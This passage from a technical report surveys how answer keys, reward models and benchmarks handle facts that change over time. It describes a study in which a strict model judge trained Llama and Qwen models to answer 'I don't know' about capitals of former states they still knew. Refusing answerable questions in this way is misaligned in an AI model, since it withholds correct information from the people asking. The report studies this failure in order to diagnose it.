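- **Update the dataset regularly.** This keeps verdicts current, but if the new verdict overwrites the old one, the record of what used to be true disappears.
- **Check before each test that the stored explanations still hold.** This finds expired verdicts, and someone then has to decide what to do with them.

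Only the first remedy preserves both the old and the new answer. Regular updates could too if the people making them added an end date to the old verdict instead of deleting it.

### What human raters and model judges are told

Chat models also learn from preference data. A rater sees two or more replies to the same message and chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its scores then serve as the reward in training. The usual formula for two replies A and B to a conversation x is

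P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score from the reward model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The formula does not include the date of the choice, so it can account for time only if the conversation or the replies mention it.

Suppose 300 raters in 2024 prefer "Joe Biden" to "Donald Trump" as the answer to who is president, and 100 raters in late 2025 prefer "Donald Trump". All 400 were right when they answered. Without dates, a reward model fits these invented labels best by giving "Joe Biden" a 0.75 probability of being preferred, which means scoring it about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than "Donald Trump". A developer who used this reward model in 2026 would reward the outdated answer. If each conversation began with its date, the reward model could learn both preferences.

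Published instructions to raters contain little that would prevent this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its instructions to raters include a reminder that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. The parts printed in the paper contain no similar advice about time and no guidance on whether to look facts up. These parts come from the final evaluation, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first, so raters might have preferred a clear, well-written reply with an outdated fact.

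Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set stricter rules in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Human annotators had to use a search engine for anything that involved checking facts, and they spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each preference pair. The team started from 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained its reward models on 26 million of them.

Searching should catch many outdated answers, but it can also introduce an error, because the public conversations may be months or years older than the annotator's search. If a user asked about the president in 2023, an annotator who looks up the answer in late 2025 will find "Donald Trump" and may prefer a reply that was false when the user asked. To avoid this, the annotator needs the date of the conversation. The researchers store five attributes with each pair, such as the type of task and how controversial it is, but none is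 a field for the date. One of the five is a guideline written for that pair, which could mention a date where one matters.

Language models did most of the labelling. They received the same guidelines as the human annotators, but Liu and colleagues removed the sentences about web search for models that couldn't browse the web. Such a model can judge a fact only from its training text and the prompt. One of the judges was GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023 according to Braun and colleagues. Without other information, it can't determine who won the US election in November 2024.

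Braun and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 300 claims that fact-checkers had examined after its cutoff. Without any tools, it chose the right one of four verdicts in 35.2% of cases, less than the 43% it would have got by always choosing "refuted". Their full system, which uses GPT-4o with web and image searches, reached 69.7%. GPT-4o alone scored low partly because it often replied that it did not have enough information, which was reasonable without a search but was the correct label for only 21 of the 300 claims. A judge that has to choose between two replies may not have this option.

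In the last stage of their work with human annotators, Liu and colleagues added judges that could search. They also showed judges similar examples that people had already labelled. With these examples, the judges agreed with the human labels 93% of the time on objective questions, compared with 75% for models working alone. But these questions include mathematics and programming, and there is no separate figure for facts that change.

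Contradictory labels may also have side effects. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features, such as text formatting, a finding they describe as under-studied. The finding concerned conflicting preferences in general. Labels from before and after a handover would conflict in the same way, but the team did not test them separately.

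None of these studies measures how raters' corrections affect a model's knowledge of what was true at earlier dates. The instructions and formulas make it possible for a model to lose that knowledge, but how often this happens is unknown.

### A label that keeps its date

A label can keep its date if it stores four things: the claim, its validity interval, a source and the date on which someone last checked it. For the question about the most populous country, the record could look like this:

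| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | China is the most populous country | India is the most populous country |
| Holds from | 1950 or earlier | April 2023 |
| Holds until | April 2023 | No end known |
| Source | UN population estimates | UN population estimates |
| Last checked | 19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 |

The UN's estimates begin in 1950, so the record should give that year only as the latest possible start of the first interval. For the second interval, "no end known" means that the claim still held on 19 July 2025, the date in the last row. It may have stopped being true since then.

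A grader could use the record as follows:

1. Find the reference date of the question. If the question has no date cue, use the date of asking.
2. Look for the model's answer among the entries. If it isn't there, treat it as never true, or as missing from the record.
3. If the reference date falls within the interval, accept the answer. If the interval ended earlier, mark the answer as outdated. If it began later, mark the answer as anachronistic.
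4. If the interval is open and the reference date is later than the last check, check the source again before giving a verdict.

For a question about 2010, this procedure accepts "China" and marks "India" as anachronistic. For a question asked on 1 December 2026, it marks "China" as outdated and sends "India" for another check, because the record is more than 16 months old. It rejects "Indonesia" on both dates, but with a different verdict from the other two, and the original key could not record any of these differences.

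Recording the interval over which an answer is true takes more work than recording the answer alone. Somebody has to find the dates, and for many facts the sources give only a year or an estimate. Labels about disputed borders also need a field stating whose view they record. But much of this information already exists, for instance in Wikidata, AVeriTeC and Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese benchmark. Where nobody can establish the interval, the date of checking is still worth recording, because noting it takes the annotator almost no effort and reconstructing it later is much harder.

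## Benchmarks that put a date in the question

A validity interval in an answer key is of little use unless the question's reference date is known. Since 2021, researchers have built tests that specify that date, some in the question and others in the key, and these tests differ in which errors they can detect.

### One question, several dates

Zhang and Choi (2021) built *SituatedQA* from questions in four existing datasets. Crowdworkers identified the questions whose answers change over time, then looked up the current and previous answers and the dates when each started and stopped being true. Zhang and Choi picked dates from these timelines and added them to the questions. In one item, the NBA basketball player with the most three-point shots is Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014.

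Both answers will stay correct because the year is part of the question. Without the year, the answer key would have gone out of date in December 2021, when Stephen Curry passed Allen's total.

Questions whose answers depend on the date are fairly common. Zhang and Choi found that they made up at least 10% of every dataset, and Jiang and colleagues, using a language model as the filter, found a similar 10.2% for Natural Questions. Zhang and Choi also give a figure of "up to 30%", but this is probably too high for ordinary questions because they deliberately included extra questions with answers in tables, which change more often. Another figure, 16.5% for a version of Natural Questions, also counts questions whose answers depend on the place.

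Zhang and Choi also tested search-based systems of the time with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. The systems still scored about 15 points lower on questions whose answers had changed since their training data was collected than on questions whose answers hadn't. So newer documents were not enough to bring the systems fully up to date, although some of the difference may be because the changed facts were harder to begin with.

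Templates make dated questions much easier to write. TimeQA (2021) and TempReason (2023) fill templates with facts from Wikidata. According to Phan and Nguyen, TimeQA has about 20,000 questions per version and TempReason has 13,823 in its test set. A typical question would be "Which team did Lionel Messi play for in 2010?" (Barcelona). TempReason questions can use another event instead of a date, as in "Which team did Messi play for after Barcelona?" (Paris Saint-Germain).

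*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) uses three versions of a question about who won an MTV award for best video: one with no date, one with "recently" and one with "In 2024". Only the last has an answer that cannot change over time.

These tests can detect a model that gives the same answer for every date, but their scores don't show what kind of mistake it made. An outdated answer, such as "Reggie Miller" for 2014, gets the same zero as the name of a player who never held the record. *SituatedQA* stores the previous answer, so a grader could tell these two mistakes apart, but the standard score counts only exact matches with the correct answer.

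### Keys that someone refreshes

Other benchmarks ask questions in the present tense and are updated to stay current. RealTimeQA took new questions from the news every week, and FreshQA regularly updates the answers to 600 questions written by people. For a question like "Who is the pope?", the answer would have had to change from "Francis" to "Leo XIV" in May 2025.

This tests whether a model or its search tool is up to date. But if the new answer overwrites the old one, "Francis" is scored like any other wrong name. Scores from before and after a refresh are also hard to compare, because both the answer key and the models have changed.

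Recent models do fairly well on FreshQA when they can search. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, used a subset of questions about fast-changing facts:

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.9% | 71.4% |

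The percentages imply that the subset has only 49 questions, so one answer changes a score by about two percentage points and the models' ranking means little. GPT-5.4 got 34 of the 49 right from memory. Many of these answers had probably not changed since its training cutoff.

The answer key for such questions can go out of date between updates. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in FreshQA and two similar datasets by hand, and found that 86% of the annotation errors came from changes in the world. In 76% of all the errors the answer had changed, and in another 10% the page cited as evidence no longer supported the answer.

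They also found that the two best systems failed mostly after retrieving the pages they needed, when conflicting information misled them. Two earlier test sets with dated documents would have missed part of this problem. Nearly all their misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always picking the newest.

To prevent this shortcut, Hu and colleagues added newer pages that answer a slightly different question. For example, if the question asks who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, a page from 2026 might name Taylor Swift, who has won the most of any artist, although some sound engineers have won more.

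The LiveSearchBench pipeline, from *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, automates some of the updating. It writes questions about recent facts and uses database queries to check that each has exactly one answer. This makes regular updates practical, but the answers are only as current as the database.

### Generating questions from a dated table

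Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) also wanted to avoid manual work. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, they point out that RealTimeQA's updates have stopped because writing the questions by hand cost too much. Their system, TDBench, generates questions from a temporal database, a table with a start and end date in each row, like the table of US presidents at the start of this report.

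The system needs to know which columns can serve as the question and which as the answer. It finds this out from temporal functional dependencies, rules that the owner of a database sets. Suppose X is a set of columns and Y is another column. X determines Y over time if, for any two rows r and s,

r[X] = s[X] and the intervals of r and s overlap ⇒ r[Y] = s[Y]

For presidents, X is the country and the role, and Y is the name. An ordinary functional dependency, which has no condition about overlap, would fail here because the United States has had both Obama and Trump as president. The temporal version allows this as long as they did not hold the office at the same time.

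A question about Brazil comes about as follows:

1. The rule "country and role determine the name" tells the software to put the country and the role in the question and use the name as the answer.
2. The software adds a condition on time. It chooses from 13 possible relations between two intervals, such as "before", "during" and "overlap". Here the term has to end exactly four months before 1 May 2019.
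3. It writes this as a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT name, end FROM Leader
WHERE date(end) = date('2019-05-01', '-4 month')
AND role = 'President' AND country = 'Brazil'
```

4. GPT-4o turns the query into an ordinary question: which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019?
5. The database runs the query and returns "Michel Temer" and 1 January 2019.

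The last step includes a date because Kim and colleagues score the dates as well as the name. They ask models to state the dates they relied on, and another model checks these against the database. This score, called "time accuracy", covers the start date, the end date or both, depending on the question. If a question needs both and the model gets one right, it scores 50%. A stricter measure counts a response as correct only if the answer and all the required dates are right.

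The table shows averages for eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, on questions about what is true now:

| Data | Answer correct | Answer and dates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (leaders, athletes and others) | 56.9% | 35.2% |
| Same-sex marriage laws | 83.5% | 40.7% |
| Carbon taxes | 48.2% | 23.1% |
| UNESCO heritage sites | 60.7% | 28.6% |
| Netflix shows | 28.6% | 22.4% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the 21.7-point gap on Wikipedia data, which is a share of all answers. About 38% of the correct answers on that data came with a wrong date (21.7 ÷ 56.9), as did about half of the correct answers on marriage laws.

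Giving the wrong accession year for the right king of Sweden is a smaller mistake than naming the wrong king, but the year still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the answer also holds for an earlier year. The automatic steps also introduce some errors. GPT-4o translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, and the model that checked the dates was right in 91.1% of the cases that people reviewed.

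Some generated questions have no answer, for instance which US president left office exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One wrong reply was "Bill Clinton", whose term ended on 20 January 2001. Even with rows from the database in the prompt, GPT-4o got only 62% of such questions right and Mixtral-8x7B got 8%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models matched the date stated in the question instead of working out the date it described.

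When someone adds a new president to the database, the software can regenerate the questions with the new answer. Until then, it treats any row without an end date as current, so if nobody has entered the end of a term, the key will contain an outdated answer.

### Whether the wrong answer was once right

The scores so far reveal little about how many of a model's wrong answers are outdated. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measures this with evolveQA, a set of 922 questions drawn from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One pair of yes-or-no questions is about how much past data a program can get from Amazon's call-centre service. The correct answer is yes to "Is it at most 90 days?" and no to "Is it at most 14 days?"

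The questions have no date, but the correct answers depend on each model's training cutoff. For each model, the researchers discarded all documents from after the cutoff and took the latest remaining answer as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified each written answer as current, outdated or never correct. In a check, its classifications were right about 96% of the time.

On the Amazon and WHO questions, all 12 models scored 6 to 31 points lower on changed facts than on unchanged ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, got 29.6% of the changed Amazon facts right and 55.4% of the unchanged ones. Results varied more on the questions about Microsoft's services, where the largest drop was 27 points but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on changed facts (17.6% against 16.9%).

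Between 23% and 54% of the written answers were outdated, and Nakshatri and colleagues report that outdated answers were more common than answers that had never been right.

The models picked the current answer in 53% to 76% of the multiple-choice questions but wrote it in only 12% to 51% of the open ones. When a model had written an outdated answer, it picked the current one from a list in 32% to 45% of cases. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models contain the newer facts but fail to recall them without help. This resembles the conflicts between office-holders that Hossain and colleagues found.

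Some of this improvement must come from guessing, though, and the lists did not always include an outdated answer. When they did, GPT-4.1-mini's score dropped by about 15% for Amazon and the WHO. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look more up to date than its written answers do.

WikiRecentChanges (Wallat and others, 2026) has a similar control group. Phan and Nguyen describe the benchmark as about 2,400 Wikidata facts that changed in 2025 and 2,381 that did not. Putting the current date and the model's cutoff before the question brought mostly small gains. That agrees with evolveQA, where adding the current date generally made no difference. Unlike evolveQA, WikiRecentChanges does not score an old answer as outdated.

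### Text from the wrong period and dates without an answer

A search tool may return a passage that is true but about another time. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested what models do with such passages. In one item, the model has to name the US president on 11 July 2007, George W. Bush, but the prompt includes a paragraph about Trump's election in November 2024. Other items pair a question about 31 December 2024 with a paragraph about an earlier answer.

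| Model | Past date, no text | Past date, later text | End of 2024, no text | End of 2024, older text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

On average, these models scored 25 points lower with later text and 10.5 points lower with older text. (The 48% and 18% in the paper are relative drops.) Zhu and colleagues conclude that models detect obsolete text more easily than text from after the question's date. That may be right, but the later-text and older-text halves use different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

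GPT-4o did worse when the dates were removed from the later passages, with the share of its answers that repeated the passage rising from 15% to 40%. GPT-4o therefore made some use of a passage's date, whereas the small models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests of outdated advice hardly used it.

*EvolveBench* also asks about dates that have no answer, such as who was president of the United States in 1712 or in 2050. The only correct reply is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that reply at least 98% of the time for both kinds of date. Llama-3-8B gave it for 62% of the dates that were too early but only 2% of future dates.

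These scores can mislead on their own, since a model that always replied "Unknown" would get 100%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 96% to 98% of the questions about impossible dates, one of the best results, but correctly answered only 33% of those about possible dates. Its refusal rate on possible dates is also needed to tell whether it recognised the impossible ones or tended to refuse whatever the date.

### How soon an answer will change

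A model could avoid some outdated answers if it could identify which of its facts have probably changed. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, built RecencyQA to test this ability. For each of its 4,031 questions, a model estimates how soon the answer will change instead of answering the question, choosing from 12 classes that run from "an hour" to "never".

For some questions, the estimate depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, but not between them. The dataset labels such questions non-stationary and pairs them with short descriptions of different situations.

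The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and the right or a neighbouring class 79% of the time. It was much worse at changing its estimate to fit the situation. When the researchers put the same question in two situations, it got each one right about 45% to 47% of the time but both right only 15% of the time, compared with about 21% if the two results were independent. The model probably often gave the same class in both situations.

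The labels are less reliable than those for past office-holders, because nobody can look up when an answer will next change. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each question 13 times. If its labels differed, the researchers classed the question as non-stationary, even if three other models had labelled it stationary. Some of the 1,121 questions in this class may be there only because they were hard for Llama to label. Human annotators agreed with the dataset's recency class for 76% of the 240 questions they checked.

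Estimates like these could still help someone who maintains an answer key decide how often to recheck each answer, such as every few weeks for an interest rate and once a year for the holder of an office.

In ordinary conversations, users often don't ask about the changed fact. *BlindToChange* (2026) covers this case with pairs of questions about 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. The direct question is whether the person has died or left the post. The indirect question does not mention the change, and the grader checks whether the model still recommends the person. A date in the question would help little here, because the model has to infer that the answer depends on the date.

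### What each design misses

The table compares the tests that score factual answers. It relies partly on a comparison by Phan and Nguyen, who count an old answer as scored only if the test labels it as outdated.

| Test | Scores old answers as outdated | Includes unchanged facts | Includes past dates | Does the key expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the date is in the question |
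| TimeQA, TempReason | No | No | Yes | No |
| FreshQA | Unclear | Partly | Mostly not | Yes, between refreshes |
| TDBench | No | No | Yes | Only for questions about the present |
| evolveQA | Yes | Yes | No | No, it is fixed at each model's cutoff |
| EvolveBench | Only in an error analysis | No | Yes | No |
| WikiRecentChanges | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, when the facts change again |

None of these tests has all four properties. The most informative about outdated answers, evolveQA, has no questions about the past. A model that learned that the limit is now 90 days but lost the fact that it used to be lower would still get a perfect score. TimeQA could reveal that loss, but its score would not distinguish an outdated answer from an invented one.

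Unchanged facts are useful as controls only if they resemble the changed ones. In *ListQA* (2026), every model scored lower on questions limited to a range of years than on timeless ones. But the two groups contain different facts, and the paper suggests that the timeless ones may appear more often in training text. In evolveQA, the unchanged facts come from different announcements than the changed ones. The controls in the Vietnamese benchmark are a closer match because they are wards and provinces that the same reform left unchanged.

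Most of these tests also consider only changes to facts found in an encyclopedia or the news. Sobhani and colleagues note that earlier datasets leave out formal amendments. To cover these, the legal benchmarks had to store each version of a rule with its own dates.

A better test could combine existing methods. It would ask the same question for a date before a fact changed and a date after, include similar facts that did not change, and grade the answers with validity intervals. This would detect both a model that never learned the new answer and one that lost the old answer. It would not show whether an undated label had caused the loss. To find that out, researchers have to train a model on such labels and compare its answers before and after training.

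## Capitals of former states: what a model learns when correct answers are rejected

Yue and Vance (2026) made this kind of before-and-after comparison in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They were studying what a model learns from its grader rather than how it handles time, but the largest loss they found concerned the capitals of former states.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Belgrade" all 32 times it was asked for the capital of Yugoslavia. After training with a strict grader, it replied "I don't know" in all six runs. It also stopped naming capitals for the Roman Empire, Austria-Hungary and South Vietnam, but still named Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan.

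To measure the loss, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before this training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones.

### A strict judge as the grader

The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 750 short factual questions per run. For each question, training worked as follows:

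1. The model answered eight times. Its instructions told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know.
2. The grader accepted or rejected each answer. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5.
3. Training made the replies that had earned more than the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely.

In the runs where Llama did worse on the capitals of former states, the judge was another language model, Qwen3.5-9B. It had no answer key. It estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and software accepted answers that scored above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the software accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the software accepted only about 35%, which required a threshold of 0.98 for Llama's answers. The judge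 gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so the software rejected it.

Such a strict grader has to reject many correct answers. If it accepts a share A of all answers and a share ρ of them is correct, it must reject at least

1 − A/ρ

of the correct ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct and the judge accepted 37%, which gives 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%. The threshold fixes this minimum but not which correct answers fall below it. On the list of capitals, the judge would have rejected 87% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 14% of those about present-day ones.

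Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those correct answers.

### Why abstaining paid

Let p be the probability that the grader accepts the model's answer. The average rewards are then

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0.5

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p, the probability that the answer is marked correct, is above 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for a common alternative that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.5.

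The grader accepted one correct answer in twelve, so answering earned an average of 1/12, or about 0.08. A model that treated former capitals as a single category could earn six times as much by refusing to answer all of them. Whether "Belgrade" is true doesn't affect the calculation, because p depends only on whether the grader accepts the answer.

### Changing only twelve verdicts

The strict judge also rejected many other answers, so the eleven rejections might not have caused the loss. To test this, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states and trained new models. The table shows how many former capitals these models refused to give, counting only those they had previously known.

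| Rejected out of the twelve | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting four answers among 750 training questions was enough to make Llama refuse most questions about former capitals. In every row, the models refused at most 6% of the questions about present-day capitals and between 62% and 71% of the ordinary test questions. Each figure is an average of only two runs. When none of the twelve answers were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the questions about former capitals and the other refused 54%, so the 31% average is very approximate.

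A second version used a much more lenient list, copied from the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve answers counted as correct (0% to 13% across three runs) and 90% when none did (79% to 100% across three runs). The models that refused most former capitals refused 6% of the ordinary test questions, while the others refused 8%, so a developer who monitored only the abstention rate would have missed the loss.

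These results also show that the arithmetic above is too simple. With four of the twelve rejected, Llama's correct answers earned an average of 8/12, or 0.67, yet it refused 85% of the questions about former capitals. Including the five training questions it got wrong lowers the average to about 8/17, or 0.47. Whether answering earns more than abstaining therefore depends on which questions the model groups together. The strict list also rejected more than half of Llama's correct answers across all subjects, which probably made it more likely to abstain in general. Yue and Vance tried and failed to predict the differences between judges from expected reward alone.

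Training also turned a judge's moderate preference for one kind of question into a nearly all-or-nothing rule. The strict Qwen judge would have accepted 25 of Llama's correct answers about unseen former states, but the trained Llama refused about 95% of these questions too. Another judge would have rejected 46% of Llama's answers about present-day capitals, but the model it trained refused only 5% of those questions.

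### Which grading errors spread

Rejecting correct answers affected the models' answers to new questions only if the rejections followed a pattern the models could detect. When Yue and Vance rejected most correct answers to certain types of question, 77% to 87% of the effect on the training questions carried over to new ones. When they rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, almost none of the effect carried over.

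When a grader accepted particular wrong answers, the models mostly learned them only for the questions they belonged to. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, because the models had learned the accepted answers one by one. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

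If an outdated answer key rewards "China" as the most populous country, a model may learn that answer for that question without becoming more outdated elsewhere. A key that rejects the current answers to most questions about office-holders could do wider damage, because a model can easily recognise such questions and might learn to refuse them all. Yue and Vance did not test this, since none of their graders made errors that depended on a date.

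### Other graders

Yue and Vance compared the strict judge with several other graders. The table again shows how many former capitals the models had known but then refused to name.

| Grader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own majority answer | 11% | 9% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 54% | 18% |
| Strict Qwen judge | 98% | 82% |
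| Majority vote of five judges, equally strict | 95% | 85% |

The models in the random-rejections row refused about as many ordinary test questions as those trained by the strict judge. Strictness alone could therefore explain about half of Llama's loss, but much less of Qwen2.5-7B's.

The effect also depends on which answers are rejected. When the graders rejected whole types of question but no correct answers about capitals, the models refused at most 2% of questions about former capitals, although they refused about two thirds or more of the ordinary test questions. When the graders rejected answers about former and present-day capitals alike, Llama refused 95% of questions about the former and 60% about the present-day ones. For Llama to refuse only the questions about former capitals, the judge had to reject those answers while accepting most of the others.

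A majority vote did not help because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When any one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve crucial training answers.

Training on the model's own majority answers worked much better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key; if not, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of model and dataset, training with this key scored within 0.2 points of training with the real one on a 100-point scale. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, where it scored 3.4 points lower because many of the model's consistent answers were wrong.

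*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It compared models trained to abstain with untrained models paired with software that withheld their least certain answers. When both answered the same number of questions, about 84% of the questions the trained models refused were ones the untrained model would have got wrong, compared with 85% of those the best software method withheld. So a judge adds little to a model's ability to choose when to abstain.

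Using a model's own majority answer as the key can reinforce outdated claims, though. If most of the 32 samples name a former president as the current one, training will reward that name. Elbadry and colleagues found that models often give outdated answers with high confidence, so this could happen fairly often.

Developers can also prevent unnecessary refusals by penalising them. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), false refusals rose substantially when abstaining on an answerable question was not penalised. But developers can apply this penalty only if they know which questions are answerable. If they had relied only on the strict judge's verdicts, they would have classified the question about Yugoslavia as unanswerable.

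### The refused answers are still in the model

To find out whether the models had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so a model that began to refuse had to continue with something else. Llama then gave a correct answer for 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name after training with the strict Qwen judge. In 87% of cases, it gave the same answer as before training. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 91% of cases.

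Before training, Llama gave "Constantinople" as the capital of the Ottoman Empire. After training, it answered "Edirne", an earlier capital, in four of the six runs. A question about the capital of an empire that lasted for centuries can have more than one right answer if it gives no date.

The same method can also detect knowledge that a model has lost. Four runs with a different set of questions were graded by an answer key that matched text too literally and rejected more than a third of correct answers, across all subjects. Qwen2.5-7B learned to reply "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, it got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training. The contrast with the 91% and 94% supports Yue and Vance's conclusion that the capitals were withheld rather than erased. A user who asks about Yugoslavia gets no answer either way, but a developer has a better chance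 of restoring an answer that is still in the weights.

### Whether the loss has to do with time

Every question on the list has the form "What is the capital of X?" The present tense is odd for Yugoslavia, and a judge that took it literally could reject "Belgrade". The judge received no date and no guidance on how to read the question.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a past-tense question, such as "What was the capital of Yugoslavia?", or one that names a year, so we can't tell whether the present tense lowered the judge's scores. Even a slight effect could matter with a threshold of 0.98.

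Other results suggest that time is at most part of the explanation. An earlier version of the test included 249 present-day places, most of them little known. After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama refused to name 80% of the capitals of such places that it could name before training, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 61%. After training with equally strict random rejections, the figures were 63% and 17%. Yue and Vance conclude that the judges treated the capital of anything other than a familiar present-day country as doubtful.

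The models also began refusing questions of the form "In what country is X?", which have nothing to do with former states. Llama refused 83% of those it had previously answered correctly and with almost no variation, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Unfamiliarity may not explain everything either, because the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia are well known. One could separate the two causes by having the judge score "Belgrade" as the answer to three questions: "What is the capital of Yugoslavia?", "What was the capital of Yugoslavia?", and "What was the capital of Yugoslavia in 1985?" If the past tense or the year raised the score, the wording would be part of the cause.

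The test with the twelve verdicts does not depend on why a judge rejects an answer. If a judge rejected an answer that used to be true because the question had no date, the same mechanism could lead the model to reject similar claims.

### Judges that compare dates

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) points out that without a reference date, a fact-checking system cannot determine which day the annotator searched. Giving a judge that date would help only if the judge used it.

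*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests whether judges compare dates when they have them. It uses 48 internet standards that newer ones have replaced. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these as numbered documents called RFCs, and an official index records which document replaced which. For example, RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later.

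The judge has to assess an answer to a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?" It also sees the titles, publication dates and abstracts of the older and the newer document, but not the sentences that mention the replacement. There are three main kinds of item:

- **Outdated answer.** The answer cites RFC 6312 and the question is about October 2026. The judge should object.
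- **Date control.** The answer is the same, but the question is about a date before RFC 6342 existed. The answer is correct.
- **Decoy.** The answer cites an older document that a newer one has amended but not replaced. It is still in force, so the answer is correct.

A judge that objects to every old document will catch the outdated answers but fail the date controls. The table shows the number of objections to each kind of item, out of 48, when the judge was given only the two texts.

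| Judge | Outdated answers (should object) | Date controls (should not) | Decoys (should not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (pilot study) | 42 | 43 | not tested |

Qwen2.5-32B caught about as many outdated answers as Gemini, but the date controls show that it objected to old documents whatever the date. When the prompt included two worked examples, one of them a correct answer that the judge should accept, it objected to only five of the 48 date controls and still caught about 43 of the outdated answers. It could therefore compare dates, but did not do so without the examples.

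The other four judges nearly always took the date into account, which is fairly easy in this task because the question and each document are dated. The judges relied partly on how similar the documents looked. Every decoy they objected to had almost the same title as the newer document, and Gemma caught only two of 15 replacements whose titles had changed.

Tests of judges rarely include such pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge must keep its verdict when an edit makes no difference and change it when an edit does. Seven judges tested on edited scientific claims kept their verdicts in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed them in only 31.9% of the cases that called for a change. The edits made claims broader or more confident and did not involve dates. A date control applies the same test, but keeps the answer the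 same and changes only the question's date.

### When the record of changes is incomplete

A developer could also give the judge a record of which documents are still in force. With a correct record, each of the four judges in the main study caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated answers and objected to fewer decoys. Software that looked up the record would have caught all 48.

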